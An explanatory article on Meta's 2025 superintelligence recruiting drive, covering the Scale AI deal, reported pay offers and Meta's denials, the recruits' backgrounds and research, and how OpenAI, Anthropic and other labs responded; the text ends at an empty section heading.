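# Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring: who joined, from where, and who stayed

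## Why Meta went recruiting in 2025 and what it offered

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is Meta's artificial intelligence division. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025, during a recruiting campaign that brought in several dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and startups. Some of the pay offers were among the largest ever reported for employees. Most of the figures come from unnamed sources, and Meta disputes several of them.

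### Llama 4 and the call to Wang

Until 2025 Meta's standing in AI rested on Llama, a family of language models that anyone could download and run. The 2023 and 2024 versions did well, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not. *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) reports that observers considered it a flop and complained of a rushed release, a lack of transparency and possibly inflated test scores. Meta also seemed to be falling behind other makers of freely downloadable models, above all the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Meta Superintelligence*, by the industry analysts Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), calls losing the lead in these models to DeepSeek the "real wake-up call".

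Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, gave his own explanation a year later in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*. A lab normally has some people improving the current model while others explore quite different methods for later ones. Bosworth said Meta had put all of its exploratory work into Llama 3 without realizing it, so it had no new methods ready for Llama 4. That left Meta behind on reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and on "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network runs for any given input. Bosworth is an insider and his account is fairly kind to Meta, but it fits the company's search for people who had already built such systems elsewhere.

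In April 2025, Zuckerberg began asking people for advice. One of them was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, a startup that uses a large force of contractors to label training data for AI developers. Zuckerberg recalled that their call lasted about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Both men told this story on a podcast in October 2026, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells it. Wang's first principle was "talent density", the idea that a small team made up almost entirely of top researchers does better than a large one. His second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the path Llama 4 had put Meta on and was ready to rebuild the team. He needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and he decided Wang was that person.

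### The Scale AI deal and the new division

To hire Wang, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which values the whole startup at about $29 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale stayed independent under a new interim chief executive, while Wang moved to Meta with a small group of colleagues and kept his seat on Scale's board. In an interview that appeared in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said the whole deal took five or six weeks.

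Goldman points out that large technology firms had been using this sort of arrangement for about 18 months instead of buying companies outright. Microsoft did so with Inflection, Amazon with Adept, and Google with Character AI. The buyer gets the people and some of the technology, and antitrust regulators have a harder time blocking the deal because it is not formally an acquisition.

Meta tried to buy other startups outright, including Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever refused, and Zuckerberg then began recruiting the startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). Zuckerberg also discussed buying Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, but the talks did not lead to a deal. Meta then tried to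 recruit staff from both startups individually. It was still doing so in August 2026, when it hired the Thinking Machines co-founder Luke Metz, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June put all of Meta's AI teams under Wang as chief AI officer. Goldman (2025) obtained the text for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, would lead the division with Wang and run AI products and applied research. Goldman noted an obvious risk in putting Wang, who is not a computer scientist, in charge of so many computer scientists.

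A reorganization in August 2025 left MSL with four parts:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, builds Meta's largest models. Most of the star recruits went here.
- FAIR is the older research laboratory that Yann LeCun founded in 2013. LeCun doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, turns the models into things people use.
- MSL Infra runs the computing systems.

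The whole division had about 3,000 employees, so "small team" describes only TBD Lab (TBD stands for "to be determined"). The New York Times reported that the lab was in a separate space beside Zuckerberg's office, in a passage that a reader quoted under furcyd's forum post, *Meta's new A.I. superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*.

### How Zuckerberg recruited

The campaign started from a list of candidates for a team of roughly 50. Zuckerberg spent his days reading research papers to find them, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*. He and two Meta executives went through hundreds of names in a group chat called "Recruiting Party" and discussed how to approach each person, including whether that person preferred email, text or WhatsApp.

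Candidates then received a message, usually from Zuckerberg himself. It mentioned their past work and asked for a 15-minute chat, according to The Verge's *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s AI hiring spree*. Dozens of people at Google alone received one. Some researchers wondered whether it was really from him, and one thought it was a hoax and didn't reply for several days.

In June 2025, when accounts of the campaign were still partly rumor, Fortune mentioned reports that interested candidates might be invited to Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto or at Lake Tahoe. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a podcast that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire. In the same interview, which Fortune covered in December 2025, Chen said that Meta had tried to recruit half of Chen's direct reports and had $10 billion to spend on talent. The $10 billion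 figure comes from a competitor and should carry less weight than one from inside Meta.

Zuckerberg offered candidates more than money. He told them that they would have room to make risky bets, that Meta's products would put their work in front of an enormous audience, and that he would pay for the infrastructure. Computing power was probably his strongest selling point, because researchers at other labs often have to compete with colleagues for time on scarce chips. In a July 2025 interview that The Information summarized, Zuckerberg implied that Meta could offer more computing power per researcher. A small team also helps, since fewer people share the machines.

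Many people still turned Meta down. Siegler, a technology columnist, quoted a report from that summer that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. He attributed the refusals to people's belief in their current employer's mission and prospects, and to their not wanting to work at Meta. Some OpenAI employees doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta, according to The Decoder (2025).

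### What is in a package

A Meta offer had three main parts: a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, according to a Bloomberg breakdown quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*. The signing bonus can be large because a researcher who leaves a successful company often gives up shares there that have not yet vested, meaning they do not yet belong to the researcher. At most technology companies, vesting takes four years. For the new hires at MSL it could take longer, and the shares typically also depended on performance, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anyone who leaves early may forfeit unvested shares, and Meta may adjust payouts to its share price.

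So a headline total is a forecast, because what a researcher receives depends on how long they stay and on Meta's share price. For example, a hypothetical $100 million package might consist of a $20 million signing bonus and $80 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. This leaves out salary, which hardly matters at this scale. A researcher who quit after one year would have the bonus and a quarter of the shares. Together these would be worth $40 million if the share price hadn't changed, $30 million if it had halved, and $60 million if it had doubled.

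Wired reported that some of the biggest packages were exceptions, with shares that vest immediately, mainly for leadership roles. The Information also heard of eight-figure cash signing bonuses (between $10 million and $99 million). Big technology companies rarely pay that much cash up front, because it gives the new employee no incentive to stay.

### The reported figures and the denials

The most famous figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI. In mid-June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering his staff "$100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year." Many outlets repeated the bonus as fact.

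Bosworth answered at an internal Meta meeting, and The Verge obtained his remarks. He called Altman "dishonest" for suggesting that everyone got such offers, and said the terms were "not [a] sign-on bonus" but "all these different things". Siegler went through both statements word by word in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses* and noticed that Bosworth disputed how many people got such an offer and what form it took, but never said that no one had been offered $100 million. Wired later reported that Bosworth had told employees that some new hires were offered that sum as total compensation.

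Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that June, called the story of a $100 million signing bonus for the three of them "fake news". There is no reason to doubt him, but his denial doesn't cover other kinds of pay or other recruits.

Other reporting supports Siegler's reading. The New York Times had written of "seven- to nine-figure compensation packages" a week before Altman spoke, so that story can't have started with him. It later reported that at least one formal offer was as high as $100 million, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Altman was probably roughly right about the size and wrong about the bonus. He had a motive to exaggerate, because he was losing staff and a huge number could stir up envy inside Meta. Bosworth had a motive to play the offers down, because he had to face employees who earned far less. The Philadelphia Inquirer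 (2025) compared Altman's claim with the $17.1 million that the median chief executive of a large listed American company earned in 2024.

In early July Wired reported higher offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year in some cases. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that such statements were false and that people had misrepresented the company's packages "all over the place". Wired's sources said that at least ten of these offers had gone to OpenAI staff. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, none of the ten people Meta had hired from OpenAI by then was offered $300 million. Both reports could be true if the people with the biggest offers turned them down, and Siegler wrote at the time that everyone seemed to have done so.

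Ruoming Pang, who had led the team behind Apple's own AI models, accepted Meta's offer. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million over several years. Most of it was in shares, and most of the total depended on stock performance targets and years of service, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. Apple made no counteroffer; the sum was more than it paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Pang has since left Meta, so those conditions could greatly affect how much of the package he receives.

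Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had dropped out of a doctoral program and co-founded a startup, turned down Meta's first offer, which The New York Times put at $125 million. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Deitke accepted a revised package of up to $250 million over four years, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Up to $100 million of it could come in the first year. This package closely resembles the offers Wired had described and Stone had called false, and it is the best evidence that such packages existed. Meta declined to comment to Axios on recruits' pay in general, so the lack of a specific denial about Deitke or Pang is not confirmation.

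The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who had once worked at Facebook. The Wall Street Journal reported that he refused a package that might have reached $1.5 billion if he stayed for at least six years. Stone called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Wired separately reported that people at the same startup had turned down between $200 million and $1 billion because of concerns about Meta's working culture and goals, according to Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1 Billion Offer To Poach Talent* (2025). Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta a few months later, though he too has since left. The disputed $1.5 billion estimate is for the offer he rejected and does not show what Meta eventually paid him.

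### Is the pay small beside the data centers?

Zuckerberg defended the offers by comparison. Paying a great deal for the best researchers, he told The Information, "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers. Some arithmetic can test this. Suppose that all of the roughly 50 people in TBD Lab received Wired's maximum of $300 million over four years:

50 × $300 million = $15 billion over four years, or $3.75 billion a year.

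The yearly pay would be about 5% of Meta's 2025 capital spending of $72.2 billion, and under 3% of the $130 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend in 2026.

This is a ceiling, and the real figure is probably well below it. Meta denies Wired's number, which Wired gave as a maximum, and even Deitke's reported package was smaller. At $10 million a year each, the same 50 people would cost $500 million, or 0.7% of 2025 capital spending. Costs could be higher at first, though. In the unlikely case that all 50 got $100 million in their first year, that year would cost $5 billion, or about 7%.

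Zuckerberg is right on the arithmetic, but the comparison leaves out the $14.3 billion Scale AI deal that brought in Wang. That is nearly as much as the maximum four-year pay for 50 researchers, although Meta also got a large stake in a working business.

It also leaves open whether the researchers were worth the money. DeepLearning.AI makes the usual argument in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* that a company spending tens of billions on hardware may as well spend a small percentage of that on the people who will use it. This argument holds only if a few dozen people determine whether the hardware produces a good model. Wang's memo rested on that assumption, and by the end of 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, was worried enough about it to take him aside several times. "I really need to impress on you that this model has to work," she told him, by his account.

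## Who joined and where they came from

In his memo of 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg named two leaders, Wang and Friedman, and eleven researchers as the first recruits. He included a line on what each researcher had built elsewhere. Fortune published the full text.

A third leader, Daniel Gross, was missing from the memo. Gross had run Safe Superintelligence and was Friedman's partner in a venture capital fund, NFDG. Siegler guessed in *Zuck's Eleven* that Gross hadn't finished negotiating, and he was probably right. News of the move came out on 3 July, and Sutskever said Gross had stopped working for Safe Superintelligence on 29 June, the day before the memo. At Meta, Gross took charge of AI products. Meta also arranged to buy up to 49% of NFDG from its investors. The fund's most valuable holding was Safe Superintelligence.

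### The named recruits

Most of the researchers' credits are names of models. GPT-4o is OpenAI's multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text. OpenAI's o-series models (o1, o3, o4-mini and others) are reasoning models. Gemini is Google's family of models, and Claude is Anthropic's. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text or other data, and then in post-training it learns to be a useful assistant.

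The job histories below come mostly from the memo and from Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley*, which took some details from LinkedIn. Few of the recruits had a public title more specific than "researcher".

| Name | Came from | Best-known work | Joined | Role at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
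| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini | Signed 27 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation; MaskGIT at Google | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini; the Operator agent | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and smaller models | Signed 27 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3; multimodal work on Gemini | Signed 27 June 2025 | Researcher |
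| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, o3 | Signed 27 June 2025 | Chief scientist |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Gopher, Chinchilla; Gemini pre-training | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Gemini post-training; vision for Waymo's self-driving cars | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running trained models for users) | By 30 June 2025 | Researcher |
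| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Speech technology at Google; Sesame's voice assistant, Maya | By 30 June 2025 | Voice lead |
| Lucas Beyer | OpenAI (Zurich) | Vision Transformer, SigLIP | June 2025 | Researcher |
| Alexander Kolesnikov | OpenAI (Zurich) | Vision Transformer, SigLIP | June 2025 | Researcher |
| Xiaohua Zhai | OpenAI (Zurich) | Vision Transformer, SigLIP | June 2025 | Researcher |
| Jason Wei | OpenAI | Chain-of-thought prompting; o1 | July 2025 | Researcher |
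| Hyung Won Chung | OpenAI | Instruction tuning (Flan-T5); o1 | July 2025 | Researcher |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | Led the team behind Apple's AI models | July 2025 | Researcher |
| Mark Lee | Apple | AXLearn, Apple's training system | July 2025 | Researcher |
| Tom Gunter | Apple | AXLearn | July 2025 | Researcher |
| Bowen Zhang | Apple | Multimodal models | After 25 July 2025 | Researcher |
| Matt Deitke | Vercept | Molmo, a multimodal model | 14 July 2025 | Researcher |
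| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founded the startup; earlier at OpenAI and Facebook | October 2025 | Researcher |

Accounts differ on Schalkwyk's last employer before Meta. The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google* lists him as a hire from Google, while both Siegler and Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, list him as a hire from the startup Sesame. He almost certainly came from Sesame, since Zuckerberg called him a "former Google Fellow" and an early contributor to Sesame.

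Zuckerberg was showing off his new hires to his staff, and his word for most of the OpenAI recruits, "co-creator", is generous. Zhao, for example, was one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, according to Wagner's *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025). The recruits' credits also overlap a lot, because Meta had hired a good part of a few teams. Five of the seven OpenAI recruits in the memo had worked on GPT-4o, and five had worked on o4-mini.

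### People who moved together

Many of the recruits already knew each other. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had worked together at Google DeepMind and then set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. They left for Meta within a year. Zuckerberg's memo omitted them, although an OpenAI spokeswoman had already confirmed their departure. Beyer said he would stay in Zurich, The Decoder reported.

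Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren signed on Friday, 27 June, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune. Wei and Chung followed in July. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* describes them as close collaborators who had worked on o1 and on "deep research", an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports.

The Apple group formed around Pang, who had come to Apple from Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. He ran a team of roughly 100 people there, and most of the engineers reported to him directly, according to *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025). Apple's new AI leadership was considering using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for Siri instead of the team's own, and morale had suffered, which gave the people Meta was recruiting a reason to leave besides money.

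Lee, who had been Pang's first hire at Apple, and Gunter, one of the team's most senior engineers, joined him within weeks. Gunter had left Apple in June and briefly worked at a startup, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta just poached two more AI researchers from Apple amid internal shakeup*. On 25 July, Zhang became the fourth of the group to leave Apple, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral carried.

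Gurman also named two July hires from other labs, Yuanzhi Li of OpenAI and Anton Bakhtin, who had worked on Claude at Anthropic.

Deitke and Tulloch came from startups they had helped found. Deitke told GeekWire that Zuckerberg had contacted him and that he received an offer soon after talking to a few people on the team. He called the project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history". Tulloch told his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab on 10 October that he was leaving. The startup said Tulloch had chosen a different path "for personal reasons", Reuters reported.

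### Pre-training: how big should a model be?

The recruits' best-known papers are public, so Meta could use the findings without hiring anyone. But it could not get from papers the unpublished knowledge of how OpenAI and Google trained their latest models. The older research is still a good guide to what kind of problem each person can solve.

Rae's field is pre-training, where he worked on a basic question of budgeting. A developer has a fixed amount of computing power, C, and has to divide it between the size of the model and the amount of training text. The cost is roughly

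C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. On a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra computing power should go into larger models. For ten times the computing budget, they advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the budget.

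They reached this result in three ways. One was to fit a formula to the models' prediction error, L:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text completely. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. For a large model that has seen little text, adding text reduces the error more than adding parameters. The earlier study missed this partly because it used the same training schedule for every model, which made the results of short training runs worse than they needed to be.

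The DeepMind team then trained a model, Chinchilla, to check its prediction. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was trained with the same amount of computing, but had 70 billion parameters and used 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests and took less computing to run. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher.

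Rae was first author on the Gopher paper and one of 22 authors on the Chinchilla paper, which showed that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. Zuckerberg credited him with leading the work on both models.

Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 rule strictly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimizes error for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

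### Reasoning and instruction tuning

In 2022 Wei, then at Google, was the first author of *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a simple method. Before asking a language model a question, the researchers showed it a few similar questions with step-by-step solutions. The model then wrote out its own steps and got more answers right. Given eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had special training for the task and a second model to check its answers. The method needed no extra training, but it worked only with sufficiently large models.

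OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o-series models to solve problems by writing out steps. The training makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to good answers. Bansal joined OpenAI in 2022 and played a key role in starting this program, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025). Zhao, Wei and Chung worked on o1, the first model in the series.

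Ten of the 22 people in the table had worked on a reasoning model at OpenAI or Google. Meta had not released one by June 2025, so this was probably the expertise it needed most.

Chung was best known for instruction tuning, a kind of post-training. A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains it on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a good answer, so that it learns to follow instructions it has never seen. Chung and colleagues did this in 2022 with Google's T5 models, using 1,836 tasks and including examples with written-out reasoning, according to the catalog *Transformer models* (2023). The resulting Flan-T5 models ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and Google released them for anyone to use. Ren and Sun had worked on post-training more recently, Ren as the leader of a post-training group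 at OpenAI and Sun on Gemini.

### Vision, images and speech

The three Zurich researchers co-wrote the 2020 Google paper that introduced the Vision Transformer. Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, process sequences of tokens. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square as a token. With enough training pictures, it matched or beat the specialized networks that researchers had used for images until then. It also made it easier to combine pictures and text in one model.

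In 2023 the same three and a colleague at Google published SigLIP, a method for teaching a model which captions belong to which pictures. Earlier methods compared each picture with all the captions in a batch and trained the model to pick the right one. SigLIP trains it to classify each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not, which is simpler to compute and works well with smaller batches.

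Yu had led OpenAI's perception team and, before that, helped lead the multimodal work on Gemini. Chang had invented MaskGIT, which generates an image by filling in many missing pieces at a time. Deitke had led work on Molmo at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, according to Bizcommunity's *Meta breaks records with $250m offer to 24-year-old AI prodigy*. Counting Zhang from Apple and the speech specialists Bi and Schalkwyk, nine of the 22 had worked mainly on images or sound. That is a lot for a lab whose most obvious gap was reasoning, but Meta can use those skills in its camera glasses and on Instagram.

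### Infrastructure

Large models are trained on thousands of chips at once, which requires software to divide the work among them. *AXLearn* (Lee, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Apple used. All four Apple researchers in the table co-wrote the paper.

AXLearn lets researchers replace one part of a model without rewriting the rest. The paper's main example is mixture of experts, the design that Bosworth said Meta had been late to adopt. Apple's engineers added it to more than 1,000 experiments with the same ten or so lines of code. They estimated that the approach used by DeepSpeed, a rival system, would have required changing over 4,000 lines. AXLearn also runs on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so Apple doesn't depend on one supplier. These are Apple's own comparisons, but the company had used the system to train thousands of models.

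Pang's group had less experience with models at the largest scale. TechCentral put Apple's cloud model at about 150 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for some competitors. Pobar's experience complements theirs, since he had worked on inference at Anthropic after about 11 years at Meta working on programming tools and performance.

### How many came from OpenAI?

Of the eleven researchers in the memo, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from Anthropic and Sesame. The three Zurich researchers bring OpenAI's total to ten. Of all 22 people in the table, 12 came from OpenAI, four from Apple, two from Google DeepMind, and one each from four other companies. Including Yuanzhi Li would raise OpenAI's total to 13, which fits Wagner's report in late July that "more than a dozen" former OpenAI employees had joined Meta in two months.

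OpenAI lost the most people to Meta, but many of them had worked at Google first. At least 12 of the 22 had worked for Google or its parent company at some point, including Wei, Chung, Pang and the Zurich three.

In July 2025, a social media user posted a longer list, naming 44 people said to be on the superintelligence team, and attributed it to an anonymous Meta employee. According to NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed*, 40% of them came from OpenAI, 20% from Google DeepMind and 15% from Scale AI. That would be about 18, 9 and 7 people.

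The list is plausible as a rough picture. Its length is close to the roughly 50 members that Fortune (2025) reported for TBD Lab in September. OpenAI's share is lower than the 64% in the memo, but the memo covered only star researchers, while about 30% of the people on the list were not researchers. Reuters confirms that Meta hired some of Wang's colleagues from Scale. But NDTV did not verify the list, and the user's claim that each person probably earned $10 million to $100 million a year looks like a guess. The list is weak evidence that any particular person was on the team.

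### Zhao becomes chief scientist

In late July 2025, Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the superintelligence group. He wrote that Zhao had co-founded the lab and had been its "lead scientist from day one", and that Meta was now formalizing the role.

The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed the paperwork, and that Meta responded by giving him the title (summarized in The Decoder, 2025). This is compatible with the earlier account, since Zhao may well have been doing the job already and used the threat to get the title formally.

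Meta already had a chief scientist, Yann LeCun, whom the June memo did not mention. Wagner reported that LeCun would keep that title, but only for FAIR. Zhao's job was to guide the science behind the models Meta hoped would catch up with OpenAI's and Google's, while LeCun worked on long-term research, much of it on alternatives to the language models Zhao was building. According to Fortune, Rob Fergus, who had founded FAIR with LeCun, had returned from Google in May to run it day to day. Both chief scientists reported to Wang.

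## How rival labs responded

### OpenAI: two messages, then money

OpenAI was the first to react. On 28 June 2025, a day after four of its researchers signed with Meta, Mark Chen wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Wired obtained the message, and Ngo (2025) quotes it in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*. Chen wrote that he, Altman and other leaders were talking "around the clock" to people with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", as The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports. He added that he would not keep anyone if it meant being unfair to the others.

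Altman wrote to staff a few days later that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta's methods would lead to "very deep cultural problems". He admitted that Meta had "gotten a few great people for sure", but said it had missed its first choices and gone "quite far down their list". He also said he had lost track of how many OpenAI people Meta had tried to hire as chief scientist. Futurism's *Leaky Ship* quotes this passage at length.

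In mid-June, Altman had said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, so his memo was already a retreat from that claim. The memo became less convincing within a month, when Zuckerberg named Zhao, one of the four who had just signed, chief scientist. Altman may still be right that Meta asked others first.

In the same memo, Altman said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its entire research organization, which Gizmodo read as a quiet concession that the mission might no longer be enough. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* was blunter: "When Meta dangles cash, it's mercenary; when OpenAI does, it's mission". The criticism is fair, though a raise for a whole department is different from a huge offer to one person.

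On 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. He cited "movement in the market" and said that OpenAI had been considering the award for several weeks, according to *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025). About 1,000 people, a third of the workforce, were eligible. Top researchers could get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the awards quarterly over two years, in shares, cash or a mixture (TechBriefly, 2025).

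A researcher with a $5 million award would receive $625,000 a quarter, or $2.5 million a year, on top of existing pay. Deitke's reported package at Meta averages up to $62.5 million a year. OpenAI's award was much smaller than Meta's top offers, but it gave a much larger group of people a reason to stay for two more years.

### Vesting and counter-recruiting

OpenAI also changed its vesting rules. Most technology companies have a "cliff", a minimum period, typically 12 months, that new employees must work before they own any of their promised shares. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was eliminating it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

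For example, a new hire might have $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If they left after five months, they would get nothing under a six-month cliff and about $417,000 without one.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff the change should encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they receive any shares. The change makes joining OpenAI less risky, but it also means new employees give up less if they leave early, so it helps recruiting more than retention. Meta's campaign can't be the whole reason for the change, because OpenAI first shortened the vesting period in April, before that campaign was under way.

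In July 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had hired four engineers for the team that runs its computing systems: David Lau from Tesla, Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Angela Fan from Meta. Only one of the four came from Meta, so the hiring looks more like ordinary competition than revenge.

Another option was to train newcomers, which Fortune (2025) suggested might be more sustainable for OpenAI than trying to outbid Meta. Fortune also mentioned estimates that only about 2,000 people worldwide can advance large language models.

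### Anthropic refuses to match

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff on Slack that the company would not respond to Meta's offers individually. He explained why in a July 2025 interview on Kantrowitz's podcast, and The Singju Post published a transcript.

Amodei's first reason was fairness. Anthropic assigns each new employee a level, which determines pay, and doesn't negotiate it. "If Mark Zuckerberg throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name," he said, you shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. His second reason was commitment to Anthropic's mission. He said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", and he doubted that such offers attracted the most enthusiastic people. He also thought that panicking and treating people unfairly harms a company more than the departures do.

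Kantrowitz objected that Meta would have talented people and plenty of chips. Amodei replied, "We'll see how it plays out," and added that he was "pretty bearish" on Meta's plan.

Amodei said that Meta had hired far fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Only two of the known hires, Pobar and Bakhtin, came from Anthropic, which supports his comparison. But Anthropic was also smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it had fewer people to lose.

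The pay policy was still in place a year later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's offers are final and that every candidate has a "culture interview". One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. That seems a weak test of commitment, since most candidates can guess the preferred answer and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

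A source told Axios that by then Amodei himself was worried that new employees were coming for the money. Many people mocked the remark online. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI lab. High pay was consistent with Amodei's earlier refusal to bargain with individuals.

### Google, Microsoft, Apple and xAI

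Google DeepMind already had a way to slow departures. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, and that Google kept paying them during that time. California courts don't enforce such clauses, so the clauses are of little use where most of Google's rivals recruit.

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had a list of Meta engineers and researchers it wanted to hire and was willing to match their pay.

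In the summer of 2025, xAI changed its vesting terms for new hires in a similar way to OpenAI. In August, Musk wrote on X that many strong Meta engineers were joining xAI without "insane" starting pay. He gave no number and was advertising for recruits at the time.

Apple made Pang no counteroffer. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, also declined to match Zuckerberg's offers, Fortune (2025) reported. Apple later sued OpenAI, not Meta, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), which also reported the allegation.

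### Should a lab match an offer?

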